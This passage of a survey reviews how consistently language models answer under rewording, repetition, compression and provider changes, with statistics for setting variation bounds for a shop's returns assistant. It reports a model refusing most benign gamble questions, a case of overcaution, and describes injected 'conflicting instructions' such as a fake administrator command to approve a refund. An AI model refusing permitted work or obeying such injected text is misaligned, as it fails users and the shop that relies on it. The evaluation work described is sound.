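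Some failures occurred with only one kind of change. Ministral 3 8B did well in most formats but scored only 58 when the prompt asked for YAML, a format for structured data. Gemma 3 12B produced no valid output in XML, another such format. A company whose software reads XML would have noticed this failure quickly, but could not have found it by testing with free text.

The overall score measures consistency, not quality. A rewording that improved every summary would lower the score, because a rise in a quality rating counts as a change just as a fall does. Models that behave very differently can also get similar scores. GPT-5.2's content changed in 14% of pairs, and a quality rating also changed in 63% of those pairs. Ministral's content changed in 29% of pairs, but a rating changed in only 34% of those.

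GPT-4.1 wrote the test data, judged the responses and came second among the models tested. Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model can miss subtle errors. Linguists checked the translations of the basic prompts but not those of the support cases and chats, where a bad translation could make a model look unstable.

### Medical questions with checked rewordings

Rewording a medical question takes more care, because embeddings may treat "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as near neighbors although their meanings are opposed. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore put much of their effort in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* into checking the perturbations.

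Researchers took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday language, or rephrasing the final question. Three other models then estimated whether the original and the rewording each logically followed from the other, and a rewording passed if at least two of the models found that they did. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after review by two language models and a clinician.

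Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted to medicine. They report two main measures of instability. Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the model's answer. Worst-case instability is the share of questions for which the model answers at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly.

Depending on the model and dataset, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer. Worst-case instability was higher, at 15% to 37%, because one bad rewording out of about nine was enough for a question to count as unstable. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on 10% of rewordings in one dataset. If those changes were independent, about 60% of questions would have had at least one changed answer. Worst-case instability was only 28%. The measure ignores changes from one wrong answer to another, which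 may explain some of the gap, but the changes also seem to cluster on certain questions, perhaps those on which the model was nearly undecided.

Rephrasing the final question and switching to everyday language, which patients use, tended to reduce stability the most. Changing an abbreviation or turning an active sentence into a passive one mattered less. Models with medical training were not consistently more or less stable than those without it.

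Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest worst-case instability on the harder dataset, 15%. Alkaeed and colleagues count this as competitive stability, but the model answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, and guessing among five options would get 20%. A question that a model gets wrong in every version adds nothing to its worst-case instability. The most accurate model, which got 72% right, had the highest worst-case instability on that dataset, 37%.

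The models also ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits. Alkaeed and colleagues repeated the test on eight of the larger models without this compression, and found that compression raised worst-case instability in 13 of 16 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on the easier dataset, compression raised it from 12% to 20%. Flouro and Chadwick had concluded that moderate compression makes a model more reliable, but their method removes parameters instead of storing them less precisely.

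Alkaeed and colleagues chose the answer by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to E, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. However, they kept the instructions, the options and the final "Answer:" the same in every version, so the mismatch between template and scoring that inflated Gemma 2's spread is less likely here. The experiment is still limited because the models had to answer at once. A model that first worked through the symptoms might be less easily swayed by the wording.

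### A gamble or a sure sum

The steadiest results come from a much simpler task and much newer models. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization Rethink Priorities, offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. The gamble has a 50% chance of paying 20 Tokens (a made-up currency) and otherwise pays nothing, so it is worth 10 on average. The sure sum varies from 5 to 15 Tokens in steps of one. For each version of the prompt, the model made each of the eleven choices 50 times.

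From these choices, Mikaelson and colleagues estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure sum at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. They fit a curve for the probability of taking a sure sum $s$:

$$\Pr(\text{sure} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s)}}$$

The curve crosses 50% at the certainty equivalent, $s = -\beta_0/\beta_1$. A cautious model chooses a sure payment of less than 10 Tokens over the gamble, so its certainty equivalent is lower.

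Mikaelson and colleagues, like Lin, separate sampling stability from perturbation stability. They measure the first as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same, and the second as the largest difference between certainty equivalents across versions of the prompt.

The versions include 37 structural variants, which give the same information in another form, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50% chance". Another 31 versions, the semantic variants, add a sentence that should not matter, such as one saying that a financial advisor will review the answer. The researchers also varied the order of the options, the response format, and the presentation (whether the eleven sure sums appeared together or in separate prompts). All figures in the table are in Tokens, and larger numbers mean less stability.

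| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presentation | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The paper's text contradicts these numbers. It describes Claude Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other models, though its scores show the least stability under the paper's own definitions. The same passage says the other models have near-zero instability, so the claim about Opus 5 is probably a slip caused by calling a measure "stability" when it rises as stability falls.

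Opus 5's movement is too large to be chance. The paper calculates the standard deviation in the first row by multiplying a standard error by $\sqrt{n}$. If $n$ is the 50 repetitions, the standard error is about 0.04 Tokens, and thirty such estimates would span roughly 0.2 Tokens by chance alone. The structural variants moved Opus 5 by more than four times that amount.

The zeros for the other models don't rule out sensitivity to rewording. For the structural and semantic variants, the table leaves out the most deviant fifth of the results, which is about seven of the 37 structural variants. A model could therefore have reacted strongly to several wordings and still show a zero, whereas the strict definition of stability covers every wording. The scale is also coarse. A model that always gambles rather than take 9 Tokens but always accepts 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, whether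 it would switch at 9.1 or at 9.9, so a small shift between those values would not show up.

### A fixed rule as the source of stability

Three models give practically the same answer however the question is worded, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is because the models calculate. A model that works out the average value of the gamble and picks the larger number will get the same result from "50%" and "5 in 10", while the wording can more easily sway a model that weighs up the situation afresh each time.

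Their tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. Across generations, the certainty equivalents mostly became more stable and moved toward the calculated value. For the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Older models also came closer to the calculated value when they could write out their reasoning or saw all the sure sums together, both of which make the comparison easier.

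But calculation and stability becoming more common together doesn't show that one causes the other. Mikaelson and colleagues looked at realistic stories in which models tended to be cautious. If only calculation produced stability, all of these should have been unstable. In three stories where a bad outcome meant less of something, such as less revenue or fewer trips, perturbations moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In three where the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, it moved by only 0.01 to 0.06, although the models were just as far from the calculated value. The researchers' revised, tentative explanation is that stability comes from having a single clear rule, whether that rule is "never let the bridge close" or "pick the higher average".

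Six stories are not many, but the idea is plausible and would apply to the returns desk. The assistant can apply "within 30 days" however a customer words the request, but it has to judge whether an item is "in good condition", and the customer's wording could affect that judgment.

The researchers also had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against the higher average. Most of the older models had calculated the average correctly but gave the story more weight. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among choices that did follow the average, the share in which the model never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its choice. If it does, some of the new stability comes from disregarding context, which is an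 improvement only when the context is irrelevant.

### Stable wording, different stakes

A model that responds the same way to a reworded prompt may still behave differently when the numbers change. In a separate experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of the gamble from $10 to $10 million. The gamble always paid either half or one and a half times its average value, so only the scale changed.

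GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral toward risk at $10. At $10 million, it would accept about 8% less than a gamble's average value in exchange for certainty, such as about $9.2 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this discount grew from about 5% to about 15%, and Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly. Two weaker models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. The paper reports no stakes result for Grok 4.6.

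A model that becomes more careful when the stakes rise can still be stable under perturbation, because larger stakes are a real difference and many people would also become more careful. But this change in behavior limits what a stability test can predict. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a fund manager who tries out a model on a small sum before trusting it with the whole portfolio. Likewise, a shop that tests its assistant only on $50 headphones has learned little about how it would handle a $5,000 order.

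Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Opus 5 and one of the leading models of 2026, refused so many of the questions that the researchers excluded it from their main analysis. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The researchers attribute the refusals to a safety filter that gives no reasons, so they could not explain them further. A user would still have experienced a very large effect from the order of the options.

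### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Perturbations | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, GPT-3.5 | Layout | Best minus worst accuracy | Median of 7.5 points |
| Hua and colleagues | Seven models from 2024 and 2025 | Instructions, option labels, reply format | Standard deviation of judged accuracy | 0.5 to 2 points on ARC-Challenge |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Eleven models, up to GPT-5.2 | Small edits, order, format, language | Pairs with changed content and quality rating | 9% to 30% |
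| Alkaeed and colleagues | Sixteen small open models | Checked rewordings of medical questions | Rewordings that change the answer | 7% to 17% |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Four leading models of 2026 | Wording, irrelevant facts, order, format | Shift in certainty equivalent | Near zero for three, up to 1.5 Tokens for one |

Model age can't fully explain why the effects in the table are large in 2023 and almost absent in 2026, because Llama 3.1 8B appears in three of the studies with very different results. Its judged accuracy on school science questions had a standard deviation of only 1 point across templates. On the easier medical questions, 7% of rewordings changed its answer, the best result on that dataset. In the ServiceNow benchmark, it was the least consistent of the eleven models, and the content of its responses changed in 64% of pairs.

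Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contrast. A multiple-choice question has four or five possible answers, so the probabilities a model assigns to them can shift considerably before its answer changes. A summary can differ in any of dozens of details, and the ServiceNow judge counted even minor differences in meaning. The gamble leaves the least room for variation because it has only two options and a short calculation shows which is worth more.

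The perturbations also varied widely in severity. ServiceNow's included translation into Japanese, a much bigger change than new option labels. None of the five studies made its perturbations stronger step by step, so their results can't be compared by severity.

The same responses tend to look stable when researchers report averages and unstable when they report worst cases. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed across prompt templates, but for one question in seven, whether it answered correctly depended on the template. Rewording a medical question once usually changed nothing, but for up to 37% of the questions, whether a model answered correctly depended on the version it was given.

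The best evidence that newer models are more stable comes from comparisons within a single study, where the task and scoring stay the same. In the gambling experiment, OpenAI's models mostly became more stable from one generation to the next. In the ServiceNow benchmark, small edits lowered the score by 5.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 2.6 for the newer GPT-5.2. Both comparisons cover only OpenAI models, and the two Claude models show that recently released models are not always stable.

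None of the five studies tested the leading models of 2026 on medical questions or open-ended office work. The near-zero figures for the gamble therefore don't show whether those models would write the same summary, or give the same diagnosis, when someone rewords the prompt.

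## How much variation in the output is acceptable

A shop that learns that 9% of its assistant's answers change still has to decide whether that is too many. It can make that decision before the test by setting a bound on variation, and the test then shows whether the assistant stays within it. The bound can apply to repeated runs of one prompt or to different wordings of it.

### What a bound has to specify

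"Answers should be broadly consistent" is not a bound, because no result could clearly violate it. A usable bound has five parts:

- the property it covers, such as the decision, the amount or the wording
- a distance, meaning a rule for how far apart two outputs are in that property
- the largest distance allowed
- the share of runs that must stay within that limit
- the confidence with which a test must show this

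For refund requests, the shop might choose the following and ask for 95% confidence in the decision row.

| Part of the output | Distance | Limit | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the reply | None | None | – |
| Approval or refusal | 0 if the decision is right, 1 if it is wrong | 0 | At least 99% |
| Amount refunded | Difference from the order record, in cents | 0 | All |

Testing cannot prove that a model meets the requirement in the last row. A model that gets one refund in 100,000 wrong could still get 10,000 consecutive refunds right. This is another reason to leave the amount to ordinary software, which can also block any refund that does not match the order record.

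The decision row compares each run with the returns policy, because an assistant that always refuses would satisfy a bound that only compared runs with one another.

In financial work, *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) requires some outputs to match exactly and lets others vary. Answers about company filings must cite exactly the same sources in every run. The legal disclaimer in a client message must match a template exactly. Totals from database queries can differ from the known figure by up to 5%.

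### Averages, percentiles and worst cases

The share of runs that must fall within the limit matters as much as the limit itself. Suppose the shop's assistant also quotes a trade-in price for a used pair of headphones worth $50. In 100 runs, 95 quotes are off by $1, four are off by $10, and one is off by $200.

The assistant's average error is $3.35, so it meets a bound of $5 on the average. It also meets that bound on the 95th percentile, because 95% of the quotes are within $1, but it fails by a wide margin on the worst case. An assistant that was always off by $6 would fail the first two bounds, though most shops would prefer it to one that is occasionally off by $200.

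A limit on the average error suits losses that add up over many customers, such as small overpayments. A percentile limit restricts how often customers get a bad quote, but not how bad that quote can be. Testing can't establish a worst-case bound, because the largest error in a sample tends to grow with the number of runs. But the shop can impose one by having software reject any quote outside a fixed range.

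### Three hundred runs without a failure

If the assistant makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ runs without an error is $(1-p)^n$. To support a claim that $p$ is below 1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs enough error-free runs that an assistant with a 1% error rate would produce them less than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

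Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 runs with no errors. For other small limits, the number of runs is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Khatchadourian and Franco report 100% consistency at temperature zero for two small models, but their 16 runs per condition only support a claim that fewer than about 17% of outputs differ.

A good assistant can easily fail the 299-run test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors. The shop can use a longer test that allows some errors, such as 473 runs with at most one error. It has to set the number of runs and allowed errors beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually pass some assistants that should fail.

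If all 299 runs use the same message, the result applies only to that message, and on a fully deterministic server the runs provide no more evidence than a single run. If each run uses a different message, drawn at random from real customers' messages, the result applies to the average error rate across customers, but one unusual wording could still fail every time.

Many jobs require a long series of successes. An assistant that handles a task correctly 90% of the time has a probability of $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ of getting it right in all of eight independent runs. Researchers who test AI agents call this measure pass^k, where $k$ is the number of runs that must all succeed. Pass@k requires only one success in $k$ attempts, which is practically certain for this assistant with eight attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but a shop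 with eight customers needs pass^k because it has to serve every customer correctly.

Pass^k also reflects how errors are distributed over tasks. One assistant might solve each task in 90% of runs, while another always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but their average pass^8 scores are 43% and 90%. The second assistant scores higher because it is more predictable, but customers with the tenth task never get a solution from it.

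### Stress testing by repetition

Electronics engineers expose weak parts by running them under extra heat, vibration or voltage. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) adapts this idea by sending a model the same prompts many times at several temperatures. The method treats each reply as an independent trial and estimates the failure rate as the share of replies that fail. Broadwater notes that replies may be correlated, for example because of server conditions, which would make the estimates less certain than they look.

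The main experiment used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Broadwater first ran a conventional test, with three replies per prompt at temperature zero. The stress test used 100 replies per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

In the conventional test, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, two of the four models, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the stress test at temperature zero, the difference between them depended heavily on what counted as a failure:

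| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

The middle definition is strict because, under the judge's instructions, a model that answers a harmful request with a safe alternative fails unless it also explicitly refuses. A company that cares only about harmful content would use the definition in the first row.

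The number of runs can't explain most of the contrast between the two tests, which Broadwater presents as a benefit of repeated sampling. An average over three replies per prompt is noisier than an average over 100, but it isn't systematically higher. Scoring the stress test's 9,000 Gemma replies with the conventional test's rubric, which gives half a mark when only the refusal is missing, produces an average of about 0.88. The conventional score of 0.978 is roughly six standard errors above that, so something else, perhaps the scoring, must have differed too. Repeated sampling does provide a usable failure rate for each prompt, which can't be estimated from three replies.

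Broadwater also projects about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma under the broadest definition. The projection would hold only if all the queries resembled the test prompts, which come from a benchmark of risky requests. A shop's customers would rarely send such requests.

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the question. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) in different runs. Some of that variation may come from the judge model, since two judge models agreed on only 89% of the verdicts.

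For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That may be enough to find out what a model usually does, but it is far too few runs to detect rare failures. If a model complies 5% of the time, three runs will miss it 86% of the time.

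### Evidence that a difference is small

Suppose the shop's provider offers a cheaper, compressed version of the model, and the shop wants to know whether the cheaper version is about as accurate. As with rewordings, failing to find a significant difference would not be enough. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin $m$, assumes that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least that large, and looks for evidence against this assumption:

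$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: |\Delta| < m$$

The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that the difference is above $-m$ and below $m$. At the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between $-m$ and $m$.

Say the shop asks both versions the same 1,000 questions. The cheaper version gets 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 50 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy is one point lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The difference isn't statistically significant ($p \approx 0.34$), but the results don't show that the versions are equivalent within 2 points either, because the interval extends past that margin. They do show equivalence within 3 points.

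A tester who picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose the verdict. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in their prediction error, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. A difference can also be real and still acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Four models did significantly better in one language than the other, but by at most 4.8 points, so they still passed the equivalence test.

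Developers of compressed models often describe them as nearly lossless. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh stresses that the claims may still be true, since the audit examined only the evidence for them.

Singh also calculates how many questions a test needs. If the two models are equally accurate overall, and exactly one of them is right on a share $p_d$ of the questions, the formula is

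$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2}.$$

In the shop's example, $p_d$ is 0.11, so a 2-point margin requires about 1,700 questions. This gives an 80% chance of passing each of the two one-sided tests, but demonstrating equivalence requires passing both, and the chance of that is about 60%, not the 80% Singh reports. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement by nearly 40%, to about 2,400 questions. Singh's tables need the same correction.

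Compression, like rewording, can change many answers with little effect on accuracy. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models from public records. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but in the median comparison exactly one of the two models was right on 12% of the questions. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. If the shop cares about individual customers, it needs a second bound, on $p_d$ itself.

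An equivalence test also accounts only for the variation it samples. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one setup of GPT-5.3-chat matched GPT-5.2 within 5 points on 635 rules. Each model answered once, with greedy decoding. The confidence interval therefore reflects variation from the choice of rules and the scoring, but not from rerunning the models or rewording the prompt.

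### Watching a hosted model for changes

A model that meets a bound in March may not meet it in April if the provider changes something. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a tool that checks hosted models every few hours. It sends each prompt in a fixed set many times, 800 requests in total, and turns the short replies into embeddings. Together, the embeddings are the model's fingerprint at that time.

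To compare two fingerprints, the tool calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results. If $X$ and $X'$ are random replies from the first fingerprint, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second, the energy distance is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The first term measures how far apart replies from different times are, and the other two subtract the ordinary variation at each time. For example, suppose an assistant used to approve a return half the time and now always approves it. If it has one fixed reply for each decision and the distance between the two replies is 1, the energy distance is $2(0.5) - 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. The test by Rauba and colleagues could miss this change.

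Stability Monitor then shuffles the replies, as that test does, to allow for chance. It accumulates evidence over successive checks and reports a change when the evidence passes a threshold. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the tool on a model they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and compression at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live monitoring in November 2025, the tool detected no changes at Moonshot's endpoint for its own Kimi K2 model, but nearly every check of the same model at another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alert. In December, the tool flagged a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

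Three of the four authors work at Project VAIL, which makes the tool, and the controlled tests covered only a few examples. The confirmed hardware switch is good evidence that the alerts can correspond to real events. But the threshold reflects the strength of the evidence for a change, not how much the change matters, so the shop would still have to rerun its own refund tests after an alert. It should also rerun them occasionally when there is no alert, because a few hundred very short replies may not reveal a change in how the model handles long conversations or uses tools.

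### Grounds for the limit

Researchers justify the margins in their equivalence tests in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between the best group of models and the next is 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. *NOLLI*'s margin of 10 points matches the tolerance its designers allow when they sort puzzles by difficulty.

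These are reasonable ways to compare models, but none of them is based on the harm a difference could do. Disagreement between human raters shows that a difference is hard to notice, but it could still be harmful.

Khatchadourian and Franco tie their 5% limit more closely to consequences. They take it from auditors' practice on materiality, the principle that an error in a company's accounts matters if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on them. But a limit that suits a company's accounts may not suit every calculation behind them. A correct database query adds up transactions exactly, so a total that is 3% too low probably means the query left some out, yet it would pass the 5% limit. Their formula for comparing numbers between runs also uses the absolute difference, not the percentage, so as written it would treat 100.00 and 100.10 as a mismatch.

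The shop could derive a limit from its own costs. Suppose 10,000 customers a year ask about valid returns, each wrongful refusal costs the shop $40 in complaints and lost business, and the shop is willing to lose $4,000 a year this way. The refusal rate $p$ must then satisfy

$$10{,}000 \times \$40 \times p \le \$4{,}000,$$

so it can be at most 1%. If the calculation also includes the $160 that a refused customer loses on the headphones, the limit drops to 0.2%, and the shop needs 1,497 runs without an error instead of 299. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from whose losses count. That is a good argument for not leaving the limit entirely to the company that runs the assistant, especially when its customers can't easily go elsewhere.

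### Bland answers and useful variety

A bound on variation needs to be paired with a minimum standard for content, such as the share of customers who must get a correct and complete answer. Without that standard, an assistant could meet any bound by answering every message with "Please contact our support team." Less extreme cases are more likely in practice, such as an assistant that stops mentioning a deadline because it sometimes got the date wrong.

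Even without evasion, a buyer who ranks models by stability alone may not pick the best one. Among Larsen's four models, Gemma 3 12B gave the most stable verdicts but refused the smallest share of harmful requests, 78.5%. Qwen3 8B was less stable but refused 92.5%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern.

For some tasks, giving the same answer every time is a fault. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types according to which differences between answers a user would find meaningful.

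| Type of task | Example | What may usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The approach |
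| Factual overview | Explain why Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Tone, theme, structure |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

A die that always lands on four is perfectly repeatable but useless. A bound on a die's variation therefore has to limit its distance from the correct distribution, in which each face has a probability of one sixth. The constant die's total variation distance from that distribution is 0.83, the largest possible for a six-sided die.

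Random sampling often doesn't produce the variety that users want. When Jain and colleagues repeatedly asked models for a metaphor about time, the models kept producing metaphors about rivers. When the researchers told the models which creative elements to vary, the answers covered an area 1.6 to 3.5 times as large on a map of embeddings. In a small study, 11 people judged whether 105 pairs of responses differed meaningfully. Judge models given the type of task agreed with the majority more closely than embeddings did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 against 0.78. So the distance measure used to bound output variation should also depend on the task.

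Product recommendations are a borderline case. A January 2026 study measured how much these recommendations vary and was a joint project of SparkToro, a market research company, and Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells tools for tracking brand mentions in AI answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, hundreds of volunteers put 12 requests for recommendations to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, 60 to 100 times per request on each platform. ChatGPT and Google returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

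In another part of the study, 142 people wrote their own requests for headphones for a traveling relative. The wordings had little in common, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 responses. The systems failed almost completely if judged on whether they produced identical lists, but their responses still showed fairly clearly which brands they tend to recommend.

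The volunteers used their normal settings, so some of the variation may come from differences between their accounts rather than sampling. The study is not peer reviewed, and Gumshoe.ai benefits if marketers believe counting mentions is worthwhile. Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, disclosed the partnership and said he had expected such tracking to be pointless. The result also hurts companies that sell rankings, since an order that hardly ever recurs is not worth tracking.

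Search Engine Land lists the number of runs needed to make such figures reliable as one of the study's open questions. Part of the answer is sampling arithmetic. If a brand appears in 65% of answers, 100 independent runs will estimate that share to within about 9 points, and about 350 runs will estimate it to within 5.

Whether this much variation is acceptable depends on who is judging it. A shopper might like getting different suggestions on different days. But most shoppers ask only once, and if a manufacturer's headphones appear in 55% of answers, about 45% of those shoppers won't see them. The shop could let its own assistant vary which headphones it suggests, but require every suggestion to be in stock, within the customer's budget and correctly priced.

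## Graceful and catastrophic failure

Some of the assistant's decisions will be wrong even if it meets every bound the shop sets. Calling such a failure "graceful" can mean that it comes gradually, that the system signals it, or that it does little harm. "Catastrophic" can likewise mean abrupt, unannounced or severe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) finds the same three concerns in the safety practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

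A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose customers' messages get longer and messier over the holidays. Three assistants might cope as follows:

| What happens as messages get messier | Gradual? | Signaled? | Little harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refunds rise from 1% of requests to 2%, 4% and then 7%. The assistant pays them at once and expresses no doubt. | Yes | No | No |
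| Past a certain length, the assistant fails on every message. It tells the customer that it cannot handle the request and calls an employee. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Past a certain length, the assistant confidently refuses every valid return. An employee reviews all refusals the same day and corrects them. | No | No | Yes |

A test that plotted accuracy as the messages got steadily messier would favor the assistant that pays mistaken refunds, even though that assistant is the only one of the three that costs the shop money it can't get back.

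### Degradation curves and the Collapse Point

A degradation curve plots performance against perturbation strength, so a tester needs perturbations of several strengths to draw one. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, by Samira Golsefid, uses five. Golsefid had a language model alter 100 grade-school arithmetic problems in seven ways. Six preserve the correct answer: paraphrases, typing errors and other noise, changes of format, irrelevant sentences, extra background, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the correct response is to say so. Automatic checks, some of which relied on language models, accepted 4,473 of 5,673 candidate alterations.

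For most kinds of perturbation, the level depends on the share of the text's characters that changed, which is easy to reproduce but crude. Each kind has its own scale, so level 3 means a different amount of change for typing errors than for extra background. For conflicting instructions, the level instead depends on how forceful the added text is, from a mild suggestion at level 1 to a fake administrator's command at level 5.

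Golsefid summarizes each curve by its Collapse Point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \min\{k : \mathrm{acc}(L_k) < 0.80 \times \mathrm{acc}(L_0)\}$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(L_k)$ is the accuracy at level $k$, and $L_0$ is the set of unchanged problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of them, so it collapses at the first level where its accuracy is below 78.4%. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. All four date from 2024 or 2025. In the table, a dash means that a model's accuracy never fell below its threshold.

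| Perturbation | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors and noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Format | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Extra background | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

No model collapsed when only the phrasing or format changed, but every model collapsed under conflicting instructions. This matters for the shop because a customer could add "Administrator: approve this refund" to a message. A single robustness score would also hide differences between types of input change. For example, GPT-4o-mini handled typing errors at every level but collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences.

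But the Collapse Point doesn't show whether a decline is gradual. Suppose two models each solve 98% of the unchanged problems. Across the five levels, the first scores 94%, 90%, 86%, 82% and 78%, while the second scores 98% on the first four and 20% on the fifth. Both have a Collapse Point of 5. Reporting the largest drop between neighboring levels would show the difference, since it is 4 points for the first model and 78 for the second.

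The threshold is also generous. The error rate of o4-mini could rise from 2% to 21%, a tenfold increase, without counting as a collapse. Because the threshold is relative, weaker models can fall to an even lower accuracy before they count as collapsed. Phi-4-mini solved 72% of the unchanged problems, so it can drop to 58%. There are also only about 130 tests on average for each kind and level, so a measured accuracy near 80% could easily be 7 points too high or too low by chance.

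### A top level with a different kind of question

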